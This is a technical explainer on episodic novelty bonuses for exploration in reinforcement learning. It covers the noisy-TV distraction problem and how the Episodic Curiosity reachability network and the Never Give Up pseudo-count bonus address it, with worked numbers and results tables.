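# Episodic memory and reachability bonuses: rewarding exploration without rewarding self-distraction

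## Why a curious agent distracts itself, and what a memory of the episode changes

An episodic novelty bonus is a reward that a reinforcement learning agent gives itself for reaching situations unlike those it has already encountered in its current attempt at a task. Researchers add such bonuses when the task's own rewards are too rare for the agent to learn by trial and error alone. They gave agents a memory of the current attempt because, with earlier bonuses, an agent could stop exploring and earn rewards by producing novelty where it was.

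### Sparse reward and the bonus

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment such as a video game, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, usually an image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and the next observation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the agent reaches a goal, dies or runs out of time. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards, in which a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1.

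A reward is sparse when it is zero at nearly every step. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning from sparse rewards to looking for a favourite cheese in a huge supermarket, with no sign along the way of whether the last turn was a good one. In one navigation task in VizDoom, a research environment that uses the game Doom, the map has nine rooms and the only reward is +1 for finding a vest. From the farthest starting room, even a perfect policy needs about 350 steps. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, found that a standard algorithm starting from that room never succeeded. An agent that never reaches the vest receives only zero rewards, so it has nothing to learn from.

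The usual fix is to add a second reward, which the agent computes for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the task reward, $r_t^{i}$ is the bonus (also called intrinsic reward) and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The sum is no longer sparse, so ordinary algorithms can learn from it. It is also no longer the task. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that never fades may pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task, and one precaution is to shrink the weight as training goes on.

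In a small world with a finite list of positions, we can measure novelty by counting the visits $n(s)$ to each position $s$, and give the agent a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. Counting fails for images because hardly any image comes up twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the reason for replacing counts with something that generalizes between similar observations, and one popular replacement was surprise.

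### Paying for surprise

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues pays for prediction error. A forward dynamics model takes the action and an embedding of the current observation (the vector $\phi(s_t)$ by which a neural network represents it), predicts the embedding of the next observation, and the bonus is the size of the miss:

$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2,$$

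with $\eta$ a scaling factor. The embedding comes from an inverse dynamics model, a network that learns to infer the action from two consecutive observations and therefore has little reason to encode anything the action does not affect.

Random network distillation (RND), from Burda and colleagues, computes an exploration bonus without predicting the future. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, and a second network learns to reproduce that vector. The bonus is the second network's error, $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$, which is large on observations unlike those in the training data and shrinks as the agent sees more observations like them.

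Both methods rely on networks making larger errors on unfamiliar input, but networks also make errors for other reasons. The RND paper lists four sources of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that is too weak or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find a good fit. A bonus equal to the error rewards all four, although only the first is novelty.

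### The television in the maze

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. An agent is in a maze with a valuable goal somewhere inside. It also holds a television remote, and each button press shows a random picture from a fixed set. What does the agent do if it is rewarded for surprise?

An illustrative calculation suggests that the agent watches television. Suppose there are ten equally likely channels. Even an agent that has memorized all ten pictures can do no better than give each a probability of 1/10. If surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of what happened, every press of the button gives a surprise of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, however many times the agent has pressed it before. With a bonus weight of $\beta = 0.01$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, pressing the button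 forever is worth $0.01 \times 2.3 / (1 - 0.99) = 2.3$, while a reward of +1 that lies 350 steps away is worth $0.99^{350}$, or about 0.03. Staying is therefore the better policy under the reward that the designer wrote down, and an agent that stays is not a sign that the learning algorithm has malfunctioned.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the television thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agent started in the room of a nine-room 3D maze farthest from the goal and received +1 for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with a surprise bonus it typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, whether the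 embedding came from an inverse dynamics model or a random network.

In runs that went on long enough, however, the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. Retellings tend to omit this. Savinov and colleagues, for example, write that the agent "learns to switch channels forever", which describes the thought experiment better than the published result. Their term "couch-potato behaviour" is still used for collecting the bonus by repeating an action with unpredictable results instead of exploring.

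### The agent makes its own distraction

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the television problem in their experiments on games, and designed the maze to show it. But the same behaviour soon appeared in environments that were not built to cause it.

In the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent with a forward-dynamics bonus, keeping everything else the same. This agent ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game setup occasionally repeats the previous action at random, so close to a doorway no model can reliably predict which room the next frame will show. This small amount of randomness produced a large prediction error, so the agent stayed there. Its final mean score was 400, against 8,152 for RND.

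The other case needs no randomness. The standard actions in DMLab, a 3D maze simulator, include a fire button. Savinov and colleagues watched an ICM agent in a navigation task shoot until it ran out of ammunition, although shooting didn't help it find the goal. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that the visual effect of a shot is predictable in principle, but predicting it takes more knowledge of physics than the agent has. When the researchers removed the fire button, the agent tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures. They suspect that a small movement changes the view most there.

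In all these cases, the agent distracts itself. At almost every step, it can take, without penalty, an action whose result the predictor repeatedly gets wrong, and it receives a reward for the resulting observation.

Noise that arrives whatever the agent does is a different problem. Hou and colleagues separate a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button, and call the resulting noise state noise and action-triggered noise. "Passive noise" is a plainer name for the former. In the cleanest version of passive noise, static covers a fixed part of the agent's view at every step. It then adds about the same amount to the prediction error after every action, which can drown the useful signal but gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. (A television that plays static on one particular wall is an in-between case, since the agent cannot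 change the picture but can decide to stand in front of it.)

ICM has a good answer to passive noise. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the image with white noise in a VizDoom task where the goal was 270 steps away. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while a variant that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. This is what the design would lead one to expect: the static carries no information about which action the agent took, so the inverse dynamics model can leave it out of the embedding. (In harder mazes Savinov and colleagues later saw passive noise lower the reward of every agent they tried, including one with no bonus, so some of the damage must come from elsewhere than the bonus.)

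The remote control defeats this defence. To infer that the agent pressed the channel button, the inverse dynamics model must detect that the picture changed. Its only inputs are the embeddings from before and after the action, so different pictures must have different embeddings. The forward model then cannot predict the next embedding, because the agent controls when the picture changes but the new channel is random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites this weakness to action-dependent televisions as part of the motivation for RND.

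RND does better with the ten-channel television, at least in principle. Its target is a fixed function of the picture, so after enough presses the second network should have learned all ten pictures, in whatever order they appear. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports, however, that RND shows the same qualitative failure as raw prediction error when its input includes the pixels of a television showing fresh static, because each visit produces a new pattern that the second network has not been trained on. RND agents can also be distracted without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents of Burda and colleagues often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull once they had collected the rewards they could get reliably, perhaps because such dangerous moments remain rare in the training data.

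Another approach is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictor, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 1991. The predictor can't learn anything from static, so watching static should earn no reward. But measuring the improvement is hard. In 2018 Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to scale easily. In 2025 Hou and colleagues proposed a version in which a second network estimates the predictor's past error, but they still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

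### Remembering the episode

Savinov and colleagues' remedy is to base the bonus on past observations instead of on predictions of what comes next. The agent begins each episode with an empty episodic memory, which stores encoded observations. At every step, it compares the current observation with the stored ones. If the observation is far from all of them, the agent receives a bonus and adds the observation to the memory.

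Savinov and Lillicrap argue that after some channel switching, all the shows on the ten-channel television are in memory, and watching it brings little further reward. The order of the shows is still unpredictable, but the agent is no longer rewarded for guessing wrong. The memory bonus rewards at most ten pictures in an episode, whereas the surprise bonus gave 2.3 per press indefinitely.

That argument depends on the number of pictures being small. If each press brings up fresh static, no pattern closely matches a stored one, and a memory that compared raw pixels would keep giving a bonus. In the 2018 paper, Savinov and colleagues also address this case by measuring distance as the number of steps the agent needs to get from one observation to another. The screen after a press is one step away from the screen before it, whatever it shows, so it is close to something in memory and gets no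 bonus. The same holds for the wall after a shot. An agent that runs in a circle gets a bonus on the first lap but none on the second. To get more, it has to go somewhere that takes some effort to reach.

In practice the agent has to estimate distances with a neural network, the reachability network, which judges from a pair of images whether one lies within a few steps of the other. The argument holds only to the extent that those estimates are accurate. Savinov and colleagues' agent still lost some reward when they put a television in its view.

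Emptying the store also settles what the agent counts as new. An episodic bonus pays for novelty relative to the current episode only, and a lifelong bonus pays for novelty relative to everything the agent has seen in training. Suppose an agent walks through the same red door in its first episode and in its five-hundredth. An episodic bonus pays about the same both times. RND, which is a lifelong bonus, pays well in the first episode and next to nothing in the five-hundredth, because its second network keeps what it has learned when an episode ends. The ten-channel television shows the price of forgetting: an episodic bonus offers its ten payments again in every new episode, whereas a lifelong bonus eventually stops offering them. (Burda and colleagues also speak of "episodic" and "non-episodic" returns. That is a separate choice, about whether bonuses after a game over still count towards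 the agent's total, and RND is a lifelong bonus either way.)

The difference between a lifelong bonus and an episodic one matters more when the environment changes between episodes. In the VizDoom task, the agent faces the same nine rooms in every episode. In the DMLab mazes that Savinov and colleagues used, the simulator draws a new layout and new wall textures at the start of each episode, and the researchers tested their agents on hundreds of levels that had not occurred in training. A task whose environment changes from episode to episode is called a contextual task. The episodic memory holds only observations from the current maze. A memory of earlier mazes is little help in telling which corridors of the current one the agent has already walked, and a lifelong bonus may be close to zero in a maze the agent has never entered because its walls resemble those of earlier mazes.

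## Building a bonus from the number of steps needed to reach a state

Episodic Curiosity, the method of Savinov and colleagues, starts from a definition of novelty on a graph. Each node is an observation that the agent could receive, and an edge joins two observations if a single action can take the agent from one to the other. Write $d(m, o)$ for the number of edges on the shortest path from $m$ to $o$. An observation $o$ is novel if every observation $m$ in the episodic memory $M$ is more than $k$ steps away from it:

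$$\min_{m \in M} d(m, o) > k.$$

If the agent had the whole graph, a shortest-path algorithm could check this exactly, without a trained network. But an agent that sees a maze through a camera has only the sequence of images from its own movement, so the reachability network has to learn from such sequences.

### Training the reachability network

The reachability network $R$ consists of two networks that train together. An embedding network $E$ turns an image into a vector of 512 numbers. A comparator $C$ takes two of these vectors and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

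$$R(o_i, o_j) = C\big(E(o_i), E(o_j)\big).$$

An output close to 1 means that the agent can probably get from one observation to the other in $k$ steps or fewer. Savinov and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, as the embedding network and applied it with the same weights to both images. Their comparator joins the two vectors end to end and passes the result through four hidden layers of 512 units each.

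The training data come from recordings of an agent in the environment. From a recorded sequence $o_1, \dots, o_N$, take pairs of observations from the same episode. A pair is a positive example if $|i - j| \le k$ and a negative example if $|i - j| > \gamma k$, where $\gamma$ is larger than 1. Pairs in between stay out of training. (The letters are those of the original work. This $\gamma$ is not the discount factor, and the $\beta$ further down is not the weight of the bonus, a role that $\alpha$ plays here.)

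In the main DMLab experiments, $k$ and $\gamma$ were both 5. The network therefore trained on pairs up to 5 steps apart as positives and pairs 26 or more steps apart as negatives, and never on pairs 6 to 25 steps apart. A step is one action, which the agent holds for four frames. Since 1,800 steps take two minutes of game time, five steps last a third of a second, so an observation does not have to be very far from those in memory to count as far.

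Savinov and colleagues say only that $\gamma$ is needed to separate the positive examples from the negative ones, but the way pairs are labelled suggests a reason for the gap. The difference $|i - j|$ counts the steps the agent happened to take, which may be many more than the shortest path requires. A positive label is reliable, because the agent did get from one observation to the other in at most $k$ steps, but a negative label may be wrong. If the agent turns left three times and then right three times, it takes six steps to return to the view it started from. With $k = 5$ and no gap, those two identical images would be labelled as far apart. Pairs just over the threshold are the most likely to be mislabelled this way, and the gap excludes them. Some wrong labels remain, since an agent that walks around a loop may be back where it was after a hundred steps. The labels also ignore direction,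 so the top and bottom of a ledge that the agent can jump off but not climb count as near each other both ways.

The network trains with the logistic loss. For a pair with label $y$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the loss is

$$-\,y \log R(o_i, o_j) - (1 - y) \log\big(1 - R(o_i, o_j)\big).$$

On average, this loss is smallest when the output equals the share of similar pairs that are positive. If two views occur together in a hundred training pairs and ninety of those are positive, the best output is 0.9. A few wrong labels therefore only pull the output towards 0.5. The network classified about 93% of held-out pairs correctly.

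Savinov and colleagues tried two ways of collecting the recordings. In the offline version, an agent first takes random actions for 2.5 million steps in DMLab or 300,000 in VizDoom, with the same action set and episode length as the later task. The network then trains on batches of 64 pairs (200,000 batches for DMLab, 50,000 for VizDoom), and the policy starts learning only after that training ends. To keep comparisons fair, the researchers counted the random steps as part of the method's training. In DMLab, they were included in a total of 20 million steps, all of which the rival methods could use to train the policy.

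In the online version, the network trains alongside the policy. Every 720,000 steps, the network makes ten passes over the experience the current policy has just collected, for about 27 rounds of training in 20 million steps.

Offline training keeps the bonus a fixed function of the memory and the observation while the policy learns, which is an advantage. But its data comes from a random agent, whose turns and steps tend to cancel out. The agent sees little of the maze beyond its starting point, and many of its negative pairs are probably closer together than their labels imply. An online network trains on data from the policy, which increasingly moves beyond the starting point. The online version got more task reward in all the DMLab goal-reaching mazes, although no experiment isolates the reason. However, online training changes the reward that the policy is trying to maximize every 720,000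 steps, and before the first round of training that reward presumably comes from a network with random weights.

### One step of the bonus

Once there is a trained network, the agent runs the same short procedure at every step of an episode.

1. Compute the embedding of the current observation, $e = E(o)$.
2. Compare it with every embedding $e_i$ in the memory, which gives the values $c_i = C(e_i, e)$.
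3. Take the 90th percentile of these values as the similarity to memory, $C_M$.
4. Compute the bonus $b = \alpha\,(\beta - C_M)$ and add it to the task reward.
5. If $b$ is larger than a novelty threshold, add $e$ to the memory. If the memory is already full, overwrite an entry at random.

The memory is empty at the first step of an episode, so an implementation has to set $C_M$ by convention. The obvious choice is 0, which gives the first observation the full bonus and stores it.

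The memory stores embeddings instead of images, so the large image network needs to run only once per step, while the smaller comparator runs once for every entry. When the memory is full, new observations overwrite random entries, so recent observations outnumber old ones, but some old ones remain.

By the graph definition, step 3 should take the maximum, because being close to a single stored observation is enough to make a new one familiar. Savinov and colleagues found that the maximum is too sensitive to mistakes by the network. Imagine a memory with eleven entries and an agent that has just entered a new corridor. For ten entries the comparator correctly gives values between 0.02 and 0.10, but for the eleventh it wrongly gives 0.97. The maximum is 0.97, and the agent gets no credit for the corridor. The 90th percentile of the eleven values is 0.10, the second largest, so the mistake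 has no effect. (In a memory of 200, the same rule disregards the top twenty or so values, including correct ones.)

The threshold in step 5 saves space, but the bonus also depends on it. If the agent stored every observation, the memory would always contain the one from the previous step, which is a single step away from the current one. With a perfect network and the maximum rule, $C_M$ would then be 1 at every step, whatever the agent did. The bonus would be constant, so it would give the policy no reason to prefer walking into the next room to facing a wall.

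Storing only novel observations leaves gaps between the entries in memory. With the same perfect network and maximum rule, and $k = 5$, an agent walking down a long new corridor stores the view at the entrance. The next five views are within reach of that entry, so the agent doesn't store them. The sixth is out of reach, so it earns the bonus and goes into memory, and the pattern repeats. The stored views end up six steps apart, and the agent can earn another bonus only by moving more than five steps past the last one. Savinov and colleagues describe this as a discretization of the embedding space.

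### What the numbers come to

In DMLab the researchers set $\alpha = 0.03$, $\beta = 0.5$, a novelty threshold of 0 and a memory of 200 entries. The view of the new corridor in the example above had a similarity to memory of 0.10. Its bonus is $0.03 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.012$, which is above the threshold, so the agent stores the view. If the agent then presses a channel button and the comparator gives the resulting view a similarity $C_M$ of 0.95, the bonus is $0.03 \times (0.5 - 0.95) = -0.0135$. This penalty is slightly larger than the bonus for the corridor, and because it is below the threshold, the agent doesn't store the view.

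| Similarity to memory, $C_M$ | Bonus, $b$ | Does the agent store the observation? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0 | no |
| 0.95 | −0.0135 | no |
| 1 | −0.015 | no |

With these settings, the bonus is negative whenever $C_M$ is above 0.5. Savinov and Lillicrap published maps that colour the agent's path by the sign of the bonus. In these maps, an agent that keeps running in a circle receives negative rewards.

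The agent can earn a bonus of at most $\alpha\beta = 0.015$ per step, or 27 over an episode of 1,800 steps. Reaching the goal in the DMLab mazes is worth 10 each time, so the bonus can in principle exceed the reward for two visits to the goal. The gap is larger in VizDoom, where $\alpha$ was 1 and episodes lasted up to 525 steps. The bonus there could reach 262.5, against a single goal reward that the researchers scaled to 5. Their agent nevertheless learned to reach the VizDoom goal every time. A designer can't rely on the weight alone to keep such a bonus below the task reward, so the bonus has to run out as the agent uses up the new places within its reach.

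The ceiling also overstates the reward for exploring the idealized corridor. Every six steps of walking bring one bonus of 0.015 and five penalties of 0.015, for a total of −0.06, while six steps of standing still total −0.09. Walking therefore yields 0.03 more per six steps, or 9 more over a whole episode, slightly less than the reward for one goal. Both totals are negative, but in an episode of fixed length only the difference between them affects which behaviour the policy learns. With the percentile rule, walking the corridor brings a positive bonus more often, because one or two near entries no longer raise $C_M$ much once the memory has grown.

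The level of the bonus matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. A mostly negative bonus encourages the agent to end episodes early, and a mostly positive bonus encourages it to prolong them. Savinov and colleagues therefore recommend $\beta = 0.5$ for episodes of fixed length and $\beta = 1$ for episodes of variable length.

Changing $\beta$ also changes which observations the agent stores, because the threshold applies to $b$ and not to the similarity $C_M$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0, the agent stores an observation when $C_M$ is below 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ and the same threshold, it does so when $C_M$ is below 1, which is practically always. The researchers used this second combination for a simulated four-legged "ant" in the physics simulator MuJoCo, whose episodes end early if its body drops too low or rises too high. They also gave the ant a memory of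 1,000 entries and replaced the percentile with the tenth-largest comparator value, which presumably stops the last few steps from cancelling the bonus on their own. Raising the threshold to $0.5\alpha$ when $\beta$ is 1 would keep the rule of storing only below 0.5.

$\alpha$ needs some tuning because the right value depends on the size of the task reward. For DMLab, the researchers tuned their settings on one task, using mazes that appeared in neither training nor testing, and averaged the final reward over ten training runs for each candidate setting. They then used the same values for every other DMLab task.

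The memory determines the reward but isn't an input to the policy. Savinov and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and chose a network without recurrent memory because recurrent networks are harder to tune. The same image of a corridor can therefore bring a reward on the first visit and a penalty on the second, and nothing in the policy's input directly indicates which visit it is. The policy can learn habits that tend to uncover new places, such as moving on when a corridor is open, but it can't learn to take the left branch because it took the right one a minute ago. The researchers list giving the policy access to the memory as a goal for future work.

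### Two explanations of why switching channels stops paying

There are two arguments for why this bonus keeps the agent from getting stuck at the television. Savinov and colleagues argue in their research paper that a press moves the agent only one step. In a later blog post, Savinov and Lillicrap argue that all the shows end up in memory. The arguments are compatible but rest on different assumptions.

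On the graph, the one-step argument is true by definition for any picture. For the trained network, it holds only if the network generalizes well enough to output a value close to 1 for two images that differ in the area showing the television, even when it has never seen the new picture. Training helps somewhat, because the random agent has the same actions as the final one. It also presses the button, so some positive pairs come from before and after a press.

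But the same training data contain a misleading cue. Suppose the agent picks at random among ten actions, only one of which changes the pattern on the screen. In a pair of observations five steps apart, the pattern has changed with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. In a pair at least 26 steps apart, it has changed at least 93% of the time. A changed pattern is therefore evidence that two observations are far apart, and the network can reduce its training error by using it. To recognize that observations just before and after a press are close together, the network must give more weight to the walls around the screen than to the screen itself. That should be feasible while most of the view still shows the maze, but much harder if the television fills the view. A screen that shows new static at every step, whatever the agent does, provides no such cue, because the pattern has changed in near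 and far pairs alike.

The full-memory argument requires much less of the network. Any comparison that recognizes a stored picture is enough, even if it has no notion of steps. The argument does require a finite set of pictures, small enough to fit in memory alongside the agent's views of the maze. With ten channels and the DMLab settings, the agent can collect at most $10 \times 0.015 = 0.15$ in bonuses per episode before the channels stop attracting it, too little to compete with a goal reward of 10.

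Varying the number of pictures on the television helps tell the two arguments apart. If the network generalized perfectly, the number would make no difference. In the paper's television tests, the offline agent's task reward fell as the number of pictures rose from 3 to 30, though plain PPO's reward also fell somewhat on one of the two maze levels. This suggests that the network is less reliable than the graph at treating new pictures as nearby, and that part of the protection comes from the set being small.

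Both texts apply the one-step argument to the fire button. The agent still fires now and then because PPO includes a small reward for keeping actions random.

### Sensitivity to $k$ and to the network's training

The method adds several settings that a designer must choose, including $k$, which defines novelty. Savinov and colleagues varied $k$ from 2 to 10 in two kinds of DMLab maze. In the mazes without task reward, they measured coverage with a score proportional to the number of grid cells the agent visits in an episode. In the mazes with a task reward, the agent starts far from the goal and earns 10 each time it gets there.

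| $k$ | Coverage without task reward | Task reward with distant goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 378 ± 18 | 28.3 ± 1.6 |
| 3 | 395 ± 10 | 20.9 ± 1.6 |
| 4 | 412 ± 8 | 31.1 ± 1.2 |
| 5 | 475 ± 8 | 24.7 ± 2.2 |
| 7 | 451 ± 4 | 23.6 ± 1.0 |
| 10 | 455 ± 7 | 20.8 ± 0.8 |

Plain PPO, which has no bonus, scored 191 for coverage and 8.6 for reaching goals, and every value of $k$ in the table beats it by a wide margin. That comparison supports the researchers' claim that the method is reasonably robust to the choice of $k$. Coverage rises until $k = 5$ and then levels off, which would make sense if a very small $k$ lets the agent collect bonuses for short back-and-forth movements. Task reward is less regular. It is highest at $k = 4$, where it is almost 50% higher than at $k = 3$, and second highest at $k = 2$. The coverage scores would therefore give little guidance to a designer choosing $k$ for task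 reward.

They also varied the number of steps for which the random agent collects data for the network.

| Steps of random play | Coverage without task reward | Task reward with distant goals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 357 ± 18 | 12.2 ± 1.3 |
| 300,000 | 335 ± 9 | 16.2 ± 0.7 |
| 1 million | 383 ± 13 | 18.6 ± 0.9 |
| 2.5 million | 475 ± 8 | 24.7 ± 2.2 |
| 5 million | 416 ± 5 | 20.7 ± 1.4 |

A hundred thousand steps is about 56 episodes, or less than two hours of game time. A network trained on that little data already gives far better coverage than PPO alone, but hardly helps the agent reach distant goals. Savinov and colleagues consider a million steps enough for good performance. The drop in performance between 2.5 and 5 million steps is odd, because more data should not make the network worse, and they do not explain it. If the extra steps came out of the same overall budget, the policy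 had less time to learn, but the drop may also just be variation between training runs.

In both tables the standard setting, $k = 5$ or 2.5 million steps, has the best coverage. This is roughly what one would expect when researchers tune all the settings together and then change one at a time. The tables show how much one wrong setting hurts performance in an otherwise well-tuned system. They are less informative about how the method would perform in a new environment before any tuning.

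### What it costs to run

Training took 1.84 times as long with the offline version as with plain PPO, and 1.09 times as long with the surprise bonus of Pathak and colleagues. Most of the extra work comes from comparing each observation with up to 200 stored embeddings, even though the agent can make these comparisons in parallel. The reachability network has 13 million parameters, compared with 1.7 million for plain PPO. The memory takes up only about 400 kilobytes, enough for 200 vectors of 512 numbers.

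Savinov and colleagues spent almost no effort on making the method faster and suspect that a much smaller network than ResNet-18 would do. They also found a simpler comparator that matches the full comparator's 93% accuracy. It embeds the current observation and the stored one using networks with separate weights, then takes the dot product of the embeddings and applies a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1). The agent could then compare an observation with the entire memory in a single matrix multiplication, which would make memories much larger than 200 entries practical.

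## Building a bonus from similarity to remembered controllable states: Never Give Up

Episodic Curiosity needs a network trained to estimate how many steps apart two observations are. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) keeps the episodic memory but doesn't estimate steps. Its agent converts each observation into a short vector and measures its distance from the vectors stored in the current episode. This comparison needs no training, but its quality depends on the vectors, so the embedding that produces them has to leave out distractions.

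### An embedding of what the agent controls

Imagine an agent in a busy city. Pedestrians and vehicles change the view at every step, so an agent that stood still on the pavement would see one new picture after another and could collect a novelty bonus for all of them. To prevent this, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues took their embedding from an inverse dynamics model, as Pathak and colleagues had done for ICM. The embedding network $f$ trains together with a small classifier $h$, which estimates the probability of each action:

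$$p(a \mid x_t, x_{t+1}) = h\big(f(x_t), f(x_{t+1})\big).$$

The position of a bus does not help with this estimate, so training does not push $f$ to encode it. Never Give Up calls $f(x_t)$ the controllable state. In the paper's Atari experiments, it is a vector of 32 numbers, compared with 512 in Episodic Curiosity.

Training gives the embedding no reason to encode details that don't help predict the agent's action, but it doesn't penalise encoding them either. Never Give Up tested what the embedding contains in Montezuma's Revenge by training a linear model to read the character's position and room from it. The model predicted position with an error of less than a tenth of its range, as expected, since position is the most useful information for working out the action. The room isn't needed for that, yet the model identified it almost 80% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.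 This extra information is useful in Montezuma's Revenge, where a new room should count as new, but the embedding could also retain irrelevant details such as pedestrians. In practice, it can still drop a good deal of noise, and it let an agent explore mazes whose wall colours changed at random at every step.

The embedding can also miss things that matter, because it learns from two consecutive observations and, as the researchers point out, the consequences of an action sometimes take longer to appear. An obvious remedy is a longer window. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), which concerns networks that predict how an environment will develop, includes a theorem about linear systems with sufficiently varied actions. If a model of such a system can recover $H$ consecutive actions exactly from the embeddings at the start and the end, the embedding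 must preserve every direction that the agent can reach within $H$ steps. A longer window would therefore bring the controllable state closer to Savinov and colleagues' reachability, at least in this idealized case.

Recent work still uses inverse dynamics models to learn embeddings. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses one to stop an embedding from collapsing to the same vector for every observation. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses one to divide the embedding into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports that this is more robust than the standard inverse dynamics loss. This suggests that the standard loss, which Never Give Up uses, does not cleanly separate the two by itself.

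### From distances to a pseudo-count

The bonus is modeled on the count-based formula $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. Since controllable states rarely repeat exactly, at every step the agent replaces the visit count $n(s)$ with a pseudo-count, in which each similar state in memory counts as a fraction of a visit.

1. Compute the controllable state $f(x_t)$.
2. Find the $k$ nearest states in the episodic memory. On Atari $k$ is 10. (This $k$ is a number of neighbours, whereas in Episodic Curiosity it is a number of steps.)
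3. Divide each squared distance $d^2$ by $d_m^2$, a running average of the squared distances to nearest neighbours. A result of 1 then means a typical distance, whatever the scale of the vectors in a particular game.
4. Turn each result into a similarity with the kernel $K = \dfrac{\epsilon}{d^2/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An exact match has similarity 1, and a neighbour at the typical distance has a similarity close to 0.
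5. Compute the episodic bonus,

$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum K} + c}, \qquad c = 0.001.$$

6. Add $f(x_t)$ to the memory, however large or small the bonus was.

The constant $c$ limits the bonus to 1,000. As written, the formula gives that maximum at the first step of every episode, when the memory is empty and the sum is zero, so implementers may want to treat the first few steps separately.

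If $\epsilon = 0.001$ and all ten neighbours lie at the typical distance, each has a similarity of $0.001/1.001$, or about 0.001. The sum is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the bonus is $1/0.101 \approx 9.9$. If one of the ten is instead an exact match, the sum rises to about 1.01 and the bonus falls to about 1, so a single earlier visit removes about nine tenths of it. With ten exact matches, the sum is 10 and the bonus is about 0.32.

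The full algorithm, in the paper's appendix, also subtracts 0.008 from each normalized squared distance and replaces negative results with 0, so any state within about 9% of the typical distance counts as an exact match. This lowers the first of the three values above from 9.91 to 9.87 and changes the other two by no more than rounding. The algorithm also sets the bonus to zero if $\sqrt{\sum K} + c$ exceeds 8. This can't happen with ten neighbours, because ten exact matches give only 3.16, and it would take at least 64 neighbours to exceed the limit.

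The value of $\epsilon$ makes a larger difference. The main text gives 0.001 for all experiments, but the table of settings for Atari lists 0.0001. The smaller value triples the bonus for unfamiliar states and leaves the bonus for familiar ones almost as it was:

| Ten nearest neighbours | Bonus with $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Bonus with $\epsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| All at the typical distance | 9.9 | 31 |
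| All at half the typical distance | 4.9 | 15 |
| One exact match, nine at the typical distance | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten exact matches | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The first two rows show that the bonus is roughly proportional to distance when nothing in memory matches. Once there are matches, it behaves like a count-based bonus, but only up to ten of them. The agent gets 0.32 for both its eleventh and its five-hundredth visit to a spot, whereas a bonus based on the true count would be 0.045 for the five-hundredth.

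Episodic Curiosity normally stores only novel observations, which keeps its bonus from becoming constant. Never Give Up can store every observation because its similarity measure is graded and falls steeply with distance. Suppose an agent moves through the embedding space in a straight line at a steady speed, and its ten nearest neighbours are its last ten states. If $d_m^2$ equals the average of those ten squared distances and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the agent earns a bonus of about 3.6 per step, more than ten times the bonus for staying still.

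The memory holds 30,000 states, and an Atari episode lasts at most 30 minutes, or 27,000 steps, so nothing has to be overwritten. Because the vectors are short, the whole memory takes up less than 4 megabytes at four bytes per number. The agent updates the embedding network used for the bonus only once per episode, which keeps the vectors in any one memory comparable.

### What each bonus gives for a switched channel

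Never Give Up's bonus depends on how much a situation differs from remembered ones in the features the agent controls, rather than on how many steps away it is, so it can disagree with a reachability bonus. Picking up a key takes one step, so a perfect reachability network would treat the situation just afterward as familiar. Never Give Up would treat it as new if its controllable state records keys. The designer may want to reward this, since a key opens up other parts of the game.

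Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tried this in Montezuma's Revenge with a hand-made state consisting of position, room, level and number of keys, and emptied the memory only after every third episode. The agent then used a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes. It did not do so with the learned embedding, presumably because the number of keys changed the vector too little.

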